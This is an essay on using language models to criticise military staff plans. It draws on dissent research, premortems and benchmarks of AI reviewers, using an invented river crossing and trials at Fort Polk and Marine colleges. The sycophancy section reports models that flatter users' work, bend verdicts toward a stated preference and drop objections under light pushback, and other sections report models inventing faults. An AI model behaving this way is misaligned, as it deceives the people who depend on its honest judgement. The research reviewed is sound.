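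Something similar may have happened in Washington during the Vietnam War. James Thomson, a former Asia policy official at the State Department and the White House, wrote in *The Atlantic* in 1968 that colleagues of George Ball, a senior State Department official, encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate when he began to doubt the war. Ball's doubts were sincere, but the role let the others hear him regularly and feel that they had considered the other side.

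The "authentic" dissenters in these experiments also followed scripts, so the term has a limited meaning. Participants responded to what they believed about the writer of the text on their screens.

### Disagreement and the search for information

A person who favours one option tends to look for information that supports it. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested whether dissent prevents this, using 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations. They asked each person for their preferred alternative, then formed groups of three. In some groups all three had chosen the same alternative, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy.

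Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent a one-sided search. Confidence explained part of the effect, because groups that were less sure of their choice were more willing to look at evidence against it. For the brigade, a one-sided search would mean asking for more reports about the northern bank's good roads and not telephoning the division about the bridges. This experiment addresses two objections to the Berkeley studies, because its participants were working adults and its dissenters actually held their views.

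Real disagreement can help even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. They divided the information so that a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began with different preferences did so more often, even when all those preferences were wrong. Because the task had a correct answer, the experiment measured the quality of the decision as well as the balance of the discussion.

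A devil's advocate and real disagreement can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course. Over several decisions, the tendency weakened in groups that had both real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate. The role may give a member who already has doubts permission to press them. If so, a devil's advocate would help least when a staff agrees completely, which is when the staff most needs one.

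### Imagining that the plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). In a premortem, all participants imagine that the plan has failed and explain why, so nobody has to act as a dissenter.

In the experiment behind the premortem, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Klein described this as a 30 per cent increase in the ability to identify reasons correctly but, as Collins points out in *The premortem*, the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. A planner who would have listed ten reasons for a failed crossing might now list 13, and the extra three could all be worthless.

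Collins also describes two later tests. Veinott and colleagues (2010) had 178 students evaluate a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or its cons alone. After the students thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. The initial drop was an improvement only if the students had been overconfident, which confidence ratings cannot show.

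The other test is closer to military work. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes. Because the scenario came from a real project, the panel could also check the lists for rare and serious problems that the original planners had missed, and the premortem teams found more of these too. The independent scoring and the known set of missed problems make this the strongest test of the technique here, though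 the teams were evaluating a plan they had not written.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) compared the premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has failed, with imagining success. They asked 53 students to judge a plan for responding to a possible security breach at a university. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task, by 0.81 standard deviations. In a second experiment, 43 students did a premortem either alone or in a group, and their confidence did not differ significantly, though so small an experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result gives some reason to think that a planner working alone, with or without a model, can use the technique.

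In the studies behind *Problems with Premortems* (2021), a premortem reduced overconfidence, but people blamed the imagined failure more on things outside their control, such as weather or bad luck, than on their own skill or effort. The officers at the river might list fog, flooding and enemy artillery but not mention that nobody had called the division.

Results were less encouraging when Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested a structured technique with intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned 50 analysts to work with or without the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst checks each piece of evidence against several explanations and looks for evidence that counts against each. Those using the technique did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent. The study did not test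 devil's advocacy, but its results are a reason not to assume that a technique will work because it forces people to consider alternatives.

### Why acting can spoil an objection

Assigned dissent did better than consensus in the business cases but worse than authentic dissent at Berkeley. These results are compatible because the comparisons differ. It is harder to explain why the business groups improved if knowing that the advocate is acting leads people to bolster their first view.

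The difference in procedure may be part of the answer. In devil's advocacy as Tung and Quaddus describe it, the planners must reconsider and revise their work until both halves of the group accept the result. Nemeth's participants could read an objection and go on as before. The business groups had something like a duty to answer objections, as supporters of a candidate for sainthood once did. Most red-team procedures lack this requirement.

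The people who raised the objections may also have benefited. Half of a business group had to study the plan and find its faults, then helped settle the final version. In the Berkeley experiments, the objections came from a script, so the results showed only how the audience responded. If inventing objections is what improves thinking, a staff could lose much of the benefit by giving that work to a language model.

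An assigned objection also carries less information than a voluntary one. In a hypothetical set of 100 draft plans, 20 have a serious flaw. A colleague who objects only when unconvinced does so for 12 of the flawed plans and 16 of the 80 sound ones. An objection from this colleague therefore raises the chance of a serious flaw from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent (12 in 28). An assigned critic objects to all 100 plans, so the chance stays at 20 per cent until someone checks the content of the objection.

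It is therefore reasonable to discount the fact that an assigned critic objected, but the content of the objection still deserves attention. A claim such as "Nobody has confirmed the bridging" can be checked with one telephone call, whoever wrote it. Information cannot be the whole explanation either, because participants at Berkeley knew that one of the devil's advocates believed the objections and still got no benefit. Nemeth suggests that an assigned critic does not show the courage of someone who takes a real risk by disagreeing. She also suggests that people treat the exchange differently, arguing in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. Her experiments established that the role mattered, but they did not separate these explanations.

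### What the experiments predict for a machine

On Nemeth's account, a language model is likely to be a poor devil's advocate. Everyone involved knows that an officer told it to object. It shows no courage by objecting, because it has no career to lose and nobody can ostracise it. Winning it over means nothing, because the next prompt can reverse its position. Officers who read its objections would probably defend their plan, much as the Berkeley participants defended their low awards.

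A model's lack of a career could also make it a better devil's advocate than an officer. When a colonel asks a captain to attack his plan, the captain may raise three safe objections and leave out the one that would embarrass the colonel. This problem could not appear at Berkeley, because every advocate delivered the full argument from a script. A model has no promotion at risk, although its tendency to please the user could soften its criticism in a similar way. Officers might also take an objection less personally from a machine than from a colleague, which would reduce the loss of goodwill that Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found. Nemeth says of the classic conformity experiments that a single challenge can free other people to disagree, even when the challenger is wrong. If the model raises an objection, a major who shares it could then speak up without being the first to dissent.

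An experimenter could test these predictions by showing officers the same objection with different labels. The labels would attribute it to a colleague who disagreed, a colleague told to object, a model told to object, or a model that disagreed when asked for a neutral assessment. Nemeth's account would gain support if officers listed more thoughts in favour of their own plan whenever the supposed writer, human or model, had been told to object. If only the human devil's advocate produced this effect, people would be judging machines by a different standard. If the objection worked better when attributed to the model asked for a neutral assessment than to the model told to object, staffs would have a reason to ask whether a plan is sound before asking for an attack on it.

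Testing whether a model is a better critic because it has no career to protect requires real objectors instead of scripts. The idea would gain support if models raised serious faults that assigned officers had noticed but left out, or if junior members spoke up more after a model had objected. Lower resentment alone would be weaker evidence, since people may be calm about criticism they have already decided to ignore.

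A researcher could test whether a staff loses something when a model raises the objections for it. Some officers would write the case against their own plan before seeing the model's, and others would only read the model's. Nemeth recommends writing a long case of this kind as a near substitute for a real dissenter when everyone agrees. If the officers who wrote first found more faults, or made better use of the model's list, the brigade's operations officer should write down what could make the northern crossing fail before consulting the model.

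## How a language model criticises a plan, and how well it finds flaws

The staff can turn to the model once the brigade's operations officer has written down what could make the northern crossing fail. The simplest method is to type one request and read the reply. The brigade did this and got six objections, only one of which mattered. A more careful staff would choose what the model reads, give it several tasks, and then sort, answer and record its objections. The steps below adapt human red-team techniques to a model, with the same invented crossing as the example for each step.

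### What the model receives

The package for the river crossing contains the division's order, the draft plan, the doctrine on crossings, the latest intelligence summary, the engineers' reconnaissance report and the staff's list of assumptions. Without the list, the model would waste objections on assumptions the staff already knows it is making.

The division's order is included because a draft can be internally consistent and still contradict the mission. Software reviewers face the same problem. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that in OpenAI's automated code review, a model that could read the whole codebase did much better than one that saw only the proposed change.

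The staff also leaves out who wrote the draft and that the commander liked the northern site from the start. The model does not need either fact, and either one could make its criticism milder.

### The instructions and the four tasks

An operations officer might give the model this prompt: "Review this draft brigade plan. Do not propose a plan of your own. For each objection, quote the line it concerns, explain what would go wrong, and name the quickest way to check it. If you find no serious fault, say so." The second sentence keeps the model to criticism. The last is needed because a model that has to return objections will return some even when the plan is sound.

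The officer then sets four tasks, each in a new conversation so that the answers to one do not shape the next.

The first way a language model can criticise a plan is to list the plan's unstated assumptions. For example, it might list the assumption that bridging equipment from the neighbouring division will arrive by four, without which the first vehicles cannot cross at five. The plan's engineer annex contains a request for the equipment but no reply.

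For the premortem, the officer tells the model that the crossing has failed and asks why. The model answers that a culvert on the approach road collapsed under the leading tanks and quotes the engineers' report on the culvert's weight limit.

Next, the model writes hard questions for each section of the staff. The intelligence officer gets a question about when anyone last saw the enemy's reserves, and the logistics officer gets one about who will refuel the leading battalion on the far bank. Another question is why a traffic post has different names in the movement and signals annexes.

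Finally, the model argues as the enemy commander. It would let the first battalion cross and then shell the only track from the far bank, because the plan sends both leading battalions up that track. The model plays the enemy only to find a weakness in the plan, not to forecast what the enemy will do.

### Sorting, answering and recording

The staff rates each objection on how much damage it would do if true and how good the evidence for it is. The section responsible for the subject then answers. Four objections remain after the staff removes repeats and questions it can answer at once.

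| Objection | Damage if true | Evidence offered | Staff's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has confirmed the bridging for 0400 | Crossing fails | A request in the annex, with no reply | Accepted: the other division says 0600, so the crossing moves to 0700 |
| Both leading battalions depend on one exit track | Heavy losses | Movement table and map | Accepted: engineers will open another exit before the second battalion crosses |
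| The culvert on the approach road will not carry tanks | Crossing fails | A line from the engineers' report | Rejected: the line describes the southern road |
| A traffic post has two names | Slight confusion | Both annexes | Corrected |

Sorting by damage alone would put the false objection about the culvert near the top, and sorting by evidence alone would do the same for the trivial one about the traffic post, because nobody can dispute it. Asking for quotations wasn't enough to expose the culvert error, since the model quoted a report accurately but applied the line to the wrong road. An engineer had to compare the report with the map.

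The log of objections and answers should also include the model's name and version, the exact instructions and the documents supplied, because changing any of these can affect the result. After the operation, the staff can record which objections proved right.

### Whether models find planted flaws

A brigade cannot know which flaws in its plan a model has missed. Researchers estimate how many flaws a model misses by planting known errors in a document and counting how many it reports.

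*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes an early OpenAI code critic for which contractors inserted bugs into programs. They then rated each critique on whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed any severe problem, and whether it contained imaginary bugs or nitpicks. Longer critiques tended to get higher ratings for coverage, so a model could appear more thorough by writing more.

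OpenAI's later reviewer, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) presented in December, works on code in daily use. It is built on GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) describes a deliberate choice to accept missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop reading a reviewer that is often wrong. OpenAI's programmers changed their code after 52.7 per cent of the reviewer's comments. This rate is a useful measure of whether people act on criticism, although a programmer may make a harmless change just to close a comment.

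Scientific papers are more like staff plans than code is, because they are long prose arguments that rest on assumptions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in June 2026, found 71, and the weakest, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Litvak had to make the errors harder to find along the way, mostly by deleting text, because the models had found nearly all of the first set.

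Together, the systems found 93 errors, and the seven that none of them found were all omissions. Litvak had removed from one paper the statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took, and no system flagged that there might be others. The brigade's unconfirmed bridging is a similar fault, since nothing in the plan is false but a reply about the bridging is missing. Asking for unstated assumptions, as the brigade did, may help. But Litvak cites an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when they had both the original and the edited version.

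How the model reads a document also affects how many flaws it finds. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 found 59.8 per cent of them when it read each paper in a single pass. It found 71.6 per cent when a program called OpenAIReview fed it one passage at a time, with the neighbouring passages and a running summary of definitions, assumptions and claims. With this help it found 85 per cent of the errors in experimental design but only 47 per cent of small changes to equations. A staff could feed the model an order of dozens of pages in the same way, so that the summary still includes the bridging time when the model reaches the movement table.

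Language models find very large faults more easily. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered 100 sound research proposals so that the experiment no longer tested the hypothesis. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 per cent to 1 per cent.

A model asked for an overall mark may barely lower it for a serious fault. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), model graders marked a project on earthquake data and seven copies, each with one planted error. The unchanged version averaged 95 per cent. The mark fell substantially only when a script generated random numbers and presented them as official measurements, and not when the headline stated a false main finding. The graders may have noticed the false finding and thought it minor, but a commander who saw only the mark would not learn of it. This is a good reason to ask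 a model for separate objections instead of a score.

### False alarms and invented flaws

GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 errors planted in Litvak's ten papers, but it made 512 comments, about seven for each planted error it found. The result is less impressive if the reader has to search through them all to find the errors. Many of the other comments may have been correct, because the papers had faults of their own, but Litvak did not check them.

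Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview on the web, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and people used it for 1,360 reviews. Users approved of 407 comments and disapproved of 283. Of those 283, 38.5 per cent were false alarms, 17.3 per cent were trivial, 15.2 per cent asked for unreasonable detail, and 22.3 per cent were correct points that the author had dismissed. Only 2.5 per cent of all comments received a vote, so these figures are better evidence of the kinds of bad objection than of how common each kind is.

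OpenAIReview ties each comment to a quoted passage and instructs the model to check whether the surrounding text resolves the concern, but false alarms were still the largest group of complaints. Nguyen and colleagues did not run the system without those instructions, so the instructions may have prevented many more false alarms.

Asking a model to find faults can lead it to report ones that don't exist. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. They asked for a bare yes or no on whether the program met its description, then for a verdict with an explanation, and then for a verdict, an explanation and a repair. On one set of 164 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrongly rejected 26.2 per cent of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 58.5 per cent when it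 also had to explain, and 73.2 per cent when it had to offer a repair as well. Between the first request and the last, the number of faulty programs it accepted fell from four to none, while the number of correct programs it rejected rose by 77.

GPT-4o was an extreme case. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 25.6 to 34.1 per cent on the same tasks, and one small open model rejected fewer correct programs when it had to explain its judgements.

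Nearly half of the mistaken rejections were based on a claimed error of logic, often without an example of an input that would make the program fail. Another 14 per cent were based on requirements that were not in the task. A critic of the river crossing could make the same mistake by faulting the brigade for not planning helicopter evacuation of the wounded when the division has kept that job. Because the objection sounds professional, a tired officer may add a paragraph to the plan instead of checking the order.

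A model may correctly detect a flaw but misidentify its cause. When GPT-4o rightly rejected a faulty program in this set, its explanation matched the visible failure 98 per cent of the time but the type of bug only 59 per cent of the time. A model could therefore correctly predict that the brigade will cross late but give the wrong reason, leading the staff to fix the wrong problem.

Jin and Chen also tried to reduce wrongful rejections by checking them with tests. When a model rejected a program and proposed a repair, they tested both versions. They overturned the rejection if the original passed and the repair either behaved identically or broke something. Averaged over the five models, wrongful rejections on that set fell from 54.8 to 16.3 per cent, though acceptance of faulty programs rose slightly for most models.

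Later work uses the tests to train the critic. In *ExecuCritic* (2026), a critic trained against the results of running the code helped reduce all seven types of remaining error on 250 problems. The share of programs that crashed while running fell from 6.7 per cent under a comparison method to 4.8 per cent. This training needs a test that a computer can run for every problem, but a military staff cannot test a plan for a river crossing by carrying it out repeatedly before the operation.

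A staff can borrow the principle by asking how it would check each objection. It can check the objection about bridging with a telephone call and the one about the culvert with a map. But it cannot find out by the next evening whether the enemy would hold its fire until the first battalion had crossed. The remedy therefore suits objections about facts on the brigade's own side, but is much weaker for objections about the enemy's intentions.

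### How the wording changes the verdict

The operations officer might ask the language model whether the plan is sound before asking it to attack the plan. The model's answer depends heavily on how the officer words the question.

Ho and colleagues took 1,099 machine-learning research proposals, with the results removed, and labelled each one sound or weak from the scores that expert reviewers had given the full paper. Twelve models judged every proposal under two prompts. The ordinary prompt asked for a structured assessment, and the strict prompt told the model to presume that the proposal was weak unless the idea and the experiments were clearly strong. On average, the models approved 74.0 per cent of the weak proposals under the ordinary prompt and 19.9 per cent under the strict one. The share of sound proposals they recognised also fell, from 91.8 to 36.2 per cent.

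At these average rates, the strict prompt catches more unsound plans than the ordinary prompt, but its rejection of any one plan is weaker evidence that the plan is unsound. In a hypothetical set of 50 plans, 40 sound and 10 unsound, the model would reject about six under the ordinary prompt, of which between two and three would be unsound. Under the strict prompt, it would reject between 33 and 34, of which eight would be unsound. A rejection therefore raises the chance that a plan is unsound from 20 per cent to about 44 per cent under the ordinary prompt, but only to about 24 per cent under the strict one.

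Under the strict prompt, some models could no longer tell weak proposals from sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 improved, recognising 72.2 per cent of the weak proposals, up from 28.2 per cent under the ordinary prompt, although its recognition of sound ones fell from 97.2 to 66.4 per cent. A prompt that helps one model can make another useless, so a staff that changes models should retest its prompts on old plans whose faults it knows.

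The labels may have been unreliable because the original reviewers had seen results that the models had not. Twelve researchers therefore judged 327 of the proposals without the results, and the models still approved 64.8 per cent of those that these experts considered unsound. At its best-balanced setting, a system that searched the scientific literature before judging also approved 65.7 per cent of the weak proposals in the part of the test where it had enough material. Adding doctrine to the brigade's package may help the model understand the plan without making it more critical.

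### Choosing between two proposals

A staff might instead show the model the northern and southern plans and ask which is better. This makes the model a recommender, but it also tests whether the model can tell a serious weakness from a slight one, as a critic must.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests this skill on AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test used only scores in which a researcher had strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals at least two points apart. For the resulting 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would agree on which proposal was better 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

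The test used so few pairs that each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 was probably worse than the researchers, but its score is not clearly different from chance, and almost every other model also scored close to chance. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and the model, because the researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal and the model did little reasoning and could not search the web.

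Models that are more capable in general are not reliably better at this kind of judgement. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance.

Before discussing their scores, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. Some disagreements were about substance, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal. A panel of officers who rate a model's objections to a military plan without discussing them might agree no more often.

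### Sycophancy

Unlike the optimism that Ho and colleagues found, sycophancy depends on someone's stated opinion. *Pander Score* (2026) defines the form that matters most for a critic as a shift in the model's support for a factual claim toward the view the user seems to hold, beyond what any new evidence from the user justifies. If the prompt reveals that the commander prefers the northern plan, a sycophantic model will rate that plan's assumptions as more reasonable than it otherwise would.

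According to the review *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models repeated a user's preferred answer more often than smaller ones did. The review also covers a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues of advice on personal relationships, in which AI systems endorsed users' actions more often than people did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical. Most of the excessive praise recorded in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) exaggerated the quality of the user's own work. A model could therefore list every flaw in the crossing plan and still mislead the staff by calling the draft excellent.

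A model may also abandon a good objection under very little pressure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work by Laban and colleagues in which merely asking "are you sure?" changed the answer in 46 per cent of cases, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. If the operations officer doubts the bridging objection and asks the same question, and the model then withdraws the objection, the staff has learned almost nothing about the bridges. The 46 per cent figure may not hold for staff work, because such results vary with how many times the user pushes back and what the user writes.

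One remedy for sycophancy is to phrase statements as questions. The officer would type "Is the northern site faster?" instead of "We chose the northern site because it is faster." Dubois and colleagues found that turning a user's statement into a question substantially changed measured sycophancy.

Hiding who wrote a plan, or which option its authors prefer, may also reduce a model's bias. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites work on such "self-blinding" as a way of reducing bias and sycophancy. It will not fix every kind of leniency, though. When Ho and colleagues masked method names and other phrases that might identify a paper, the models' verdicts changed by only about one percentage point. Those models were lenient towards proposals from strangers, so masking had little favouritism to remove. Telling a model "my commander wrote this" can introduce favouritism, which a staff officer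 can avoid by leaving the sentence out.

### Shared blind spots

If the same model writes and criticises the brigade's plan, it may miss its own assumptions. The plan might treat the bridging as certain because the military writing the model was trained on usually treats scheduled equipment that way, and the model may then find nothing to question for the same reason. Jin and Chen cite evidence that models acting as judges can favour text that resembles their own.

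OpenAI accepts this risk in its code review, where the writer and the reviewer are the same Codex model. Trębacz reports that the reviewer examines all of the company's internal code changes and that more than 80 per cent of developers' reactions are positive, so review by the same model is evidently useful. But developers can only react to the comments they receive, so the figure does not account for faults that the writer and reviewer both missed.

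Litvak's test suggests that running the same model again may add little. Litvak ran the general-purpose models on the papers three times, and the repeat runs produced no further errors, though different settings might have varied the answers more. Combining different models did help. Together, the general-purpose models found 91 errors, 20 more than the best of them alone.

Their misses still overlapped. Nguyen and colleagues ran six models through OpenAIReview, and the share of errors each one missed ranged from 28.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 67.0 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. If the misses had been unrelated, the share missed by all six would have been the product of their individual rates, which is less than 1 per cent. The actual share was 16.7 per cent. Some errors are harder than others for any reader, and some of the planted changes may not have been errors at all. When Nguyen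 and colleagues checked 40 of them by hand, they judged two to be harmless and five to be doubtful. Such changes could account for much of the overlap, but Litvak's seven omissions, which every system also missed, suggest that part of it is real.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the comments of three AI systems with those of the official human reviewers on 70 machine-learning papers. Humans wrote 39 per cent of all the comments but 80 per cent of those about the paper as a whole, such as its novelty. The AI systems wrote more of the comments on experiments, claims and formulas. This suggests that the brigade could use models to compare annexes and timetables, and keep at least one officer free to ask whether crossing the river is the right way to carry out the mission.

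A second model costs very little to run. Litvak paid about 30 cents per paper for GPT-5.5. The larger burden is on the staff's time, because another model produces new false alarms as well as new findings. If each objection takes five minutes to check, 50 objections take more than four of the brigade's 48 hours.

In all of these tests, the critics reviewed documents they had not written. Researchers could test directly whether a model overlooks faults in its own plans by having two models each write a set of plans and criticise both sets, with officers identifying the real faults. If each model missed more of the faults in its own plans than the other model did, staffs would have a firm reason to use one model to write a plan and another to criticise it.

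### Tests on tactical planning material

Unlike military plans, research papers and computer programs don't involve an enemy or terrain. Most of the few tests on military material had models write plans rather than criticise them, but the models' mistakes are still relevant because a critic has to read the same maps and orders.

Hans, Ustun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios*, used GPT-4o to help produce operations orders for exercises at the US Army's staff college. At first they described the ground only in words, and the models often misread the layout, confused directions or failed to connect the terrain with the movement of units. Large, detailed maps did not solve the problem, because they gave the model too much irrelevant information. The researchers got better results by drawing a simple map for each question, showing only the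 relevant places, obstacles and control lines. They reported this improvement as part of a proof of concept and did not count errors before and after.

The brigade's false objection about the culvert is a mistake of this sort. To reduce such mistakes, a staff should add a plain sketch of the two crossing sites and their roads to the model's package and check every objection about terrain against the full map.

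For *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (2025), Schroder, Raskin and colleagues trained a model further on military manuals in Palantir's AIP software platform and had it develop courses of action for a battalion. Senior military professionals wrote the scenarios. The system produced effective plans for some of them, but it also misinterpreted data, gave inconsistent outputs and handled graphics poorly. Inconsistency would be as much of a problem in a critic as in a planner. If the model raises the bridging problem in one run and omits it in another run on the same plan, a staff that sees only the second response may think its timetable is safe.

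Neither project measured how many faults a model finds in a military plan, but the planted-error method would be easy to apply to one. The staff college already has a set of related fictional orders, from a joint task force down to a brigade. An experimenter could delete a confirmation from an annex in one copy, move a unit to the wrong road in a second and leave a third unchanged. Officers and models would then review the same orders for the same length of time. The experimenter would need the unchanged copy to measure how many objections each critic raises when no error has been planted.

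## Military trials in which a model questioned or advised planners

In April 2026 a brigade of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division used AI tools throughout its planning at Fort Polk, Louisiana, and one of its officers had a model question the plan. In most other military trials, the model has advised planners by proposing options or answering questions. Those trials are still relevant to models used as critics, because the same busy officers have to consider both the options and the objections.

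### The brigade at Fort Polk

Brigades that visit the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk fight a resident opposing force known as Geronimo. Three captains on the staff of the 3rd Mobile Brigade, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described their rotation there for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

The brigade's executive officer, who coordinates the staff, asked an AI tool for pointed questions about each part of the operation. One was what the brigade's biggest vulnerability would be during a forward passage of lines, in which one unit moves through another's positions towards the enemy. Another was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. The executive officer took the questions into the synchronisation meeting, where the staff sections check that their parts of the plan fit together.

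The question about an early breakthrough is a good example of what a critic can add. Staffs worry about being late, but being early can be worse if the guns are still firing on an objective that their own infantry has already reached. Taking questions from a model is also fairly safe, because the section concerned can dismiss an irrelevant one in about a minute.

This arrangement made the questions harder to ignore than those of many red teams, because the executive officer asked them in front of the officers' colleagues. It also makes the model's contribution hard to isolate. The officers may have been responding to the executive officer's rank, and an experienced executive officer with an hour to spare might have written equally good questions. The captains do not report how many questions the tool produced, how many were useless, or whether any changed the plan.

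The staff kept AI out of course-of-action development, which the captains call the most important finding of the rotation. The plans officer developed the concepts by hand, at the map, with the commander and the operations officer. For one defensive operation, he then talked through the plan for about 20 minutes while a transcription tool recorded him. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the correct format.

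Colonel Ryan Bell, the brigade's commander, gave reporters a separate account on 25 June, and the Army published the transcript as *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026). Bell agreed that the staff had not used AI to develop courses of action, but he said this was because large language models do not really understand three-dimensional space, a defect that later models might not have. The captains instead argue that deciding where to mass forces and which risks to accept belongs to the commander, and no improvement in the software would change that.

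Bell also said that the brigade could use AI to "Red Team" its courses of action. DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026) reported that the staff did use it to look for flaws in them, but neither Bell nor the captains described a flaw that it found. If Bell is right about three-dimensional space, the models' criticism has the same limit as their plans. A model that cannot work out the shape of a ridge cannot work out whether a machine gun on it covers the crossing site. Its questions about timing, supply and coordination would be more useful.

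The tools made serious errors in their other work for the brigade. The captains list wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that units use to coordinate their movement), invented names for control measures, and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors because they treated all AI output as unverified. The list omits any errors that nobody caught, and the captains give no count from which to calculate an error rate. They also don't say whether the executive officer's questions contained similar mistakes. A critic that misjudged a travel time by an hour could object to a sound timetable or miss the flaw in an unworkable one.

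The strongest claims for the rotation are about time. The brigade produced three full orders in about 23 hours each, which left subordinate units the two-thirds of the planning time that the Army wants them to have. The captains say it sent out a warning order, the early notice that lets battalions start preparing, within an hour of receiving the division's order. In Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, Bell says this took under half an hour. He also said that the faster paperwork let the staff spend more time on wargaming. If so, AI may have helped the brigade test its plan mainly by giving people time to do it. But the brigade also arrived with more than 500 drones and had been building AI into its planning for a year, and neither account compares it with a similar brigade that had none of this.

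### Planning exercises at military colleges

In 2023 a volunteer team from the AI company Scale AI built a language model called Hermes for an exercise at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. Jensen and Tadross (2023) report in *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* that students used Hermes to research topics ranging from regional economic links to how an adversary uses diesel submarines, and to refine their courses of action. Jensen and Tadross concluded that falsification, the attempt to prove a claim wrong, remained a human job. Jensen taught at the school and Tadross worked for Scale AI, so both had an interest in the project.

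A longer trial followed at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College in the 2024–2025 academic year, when the college gave a small number of students a language-model tool in four of its five planning exercises. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), written by a faculty member and a graduate of the college, draws on student surveys and the vendor's usage records.

Students were far more likely to use the tool early in planning, especially in mission analysis, than in later steps. Those who used it later rated its answers higher, perhaps because those who persisted had learned to use it well. The drop in use is a problem for anyone who wants the tool to act as a critic, because during mission analysis it can question assumptions but has no plan to attack yet, and students used it less once they had written one.

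Students also turned to the tool more readily outside their own specialities. An Army artillery officer said he was much keener to use it when an exercise made him a logistics or information planner. In the year's last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields and often found the tool's output redundant. Relying on the tool mainly in unfamiliar fields is sensible for looking up information but a poor way to get criticism of a plan. A logistics officer would know at once that an objection about fuel was wrong, while an artillery officer filling that role might rewrite the plan to address it.

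It is hard to say how much of the decline in use came from the students' expertise. The exercise in which they worked in their own specialities was also the largest and came at the end of the year, when any novelty had worn off. Many students had struggled to get useful results, and Chapa and Cantu report that enthusiasm quickly turned to frustration.

Students in the small groups often asked one another instead of the tool. Chapa and Cantu treat this as a problem of organisation. It may also have been good judgement, since sincere disagreement between colleagues helped more than assigned dissent in several of the experiments on human groups. But a group that talks only to itself does badly when all its members share the same mistake, and consulting a model could help in that case.

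Chapa and Cantu propose fixed checkpoints as a remedy. Teams would have to use the model's output during initial mission analysis, when comparing courses of action, and when assessing risk, with prompts written in advance. One purpose would be to test assumptions, so the brigade at the river would have to ask about its bridging before choosing the northern site, even if every officer was happy with that site. The proposal follows reasonably from the pattern of use, but the college has not reported a trial of it, and a compulsory step can easily become a formality.

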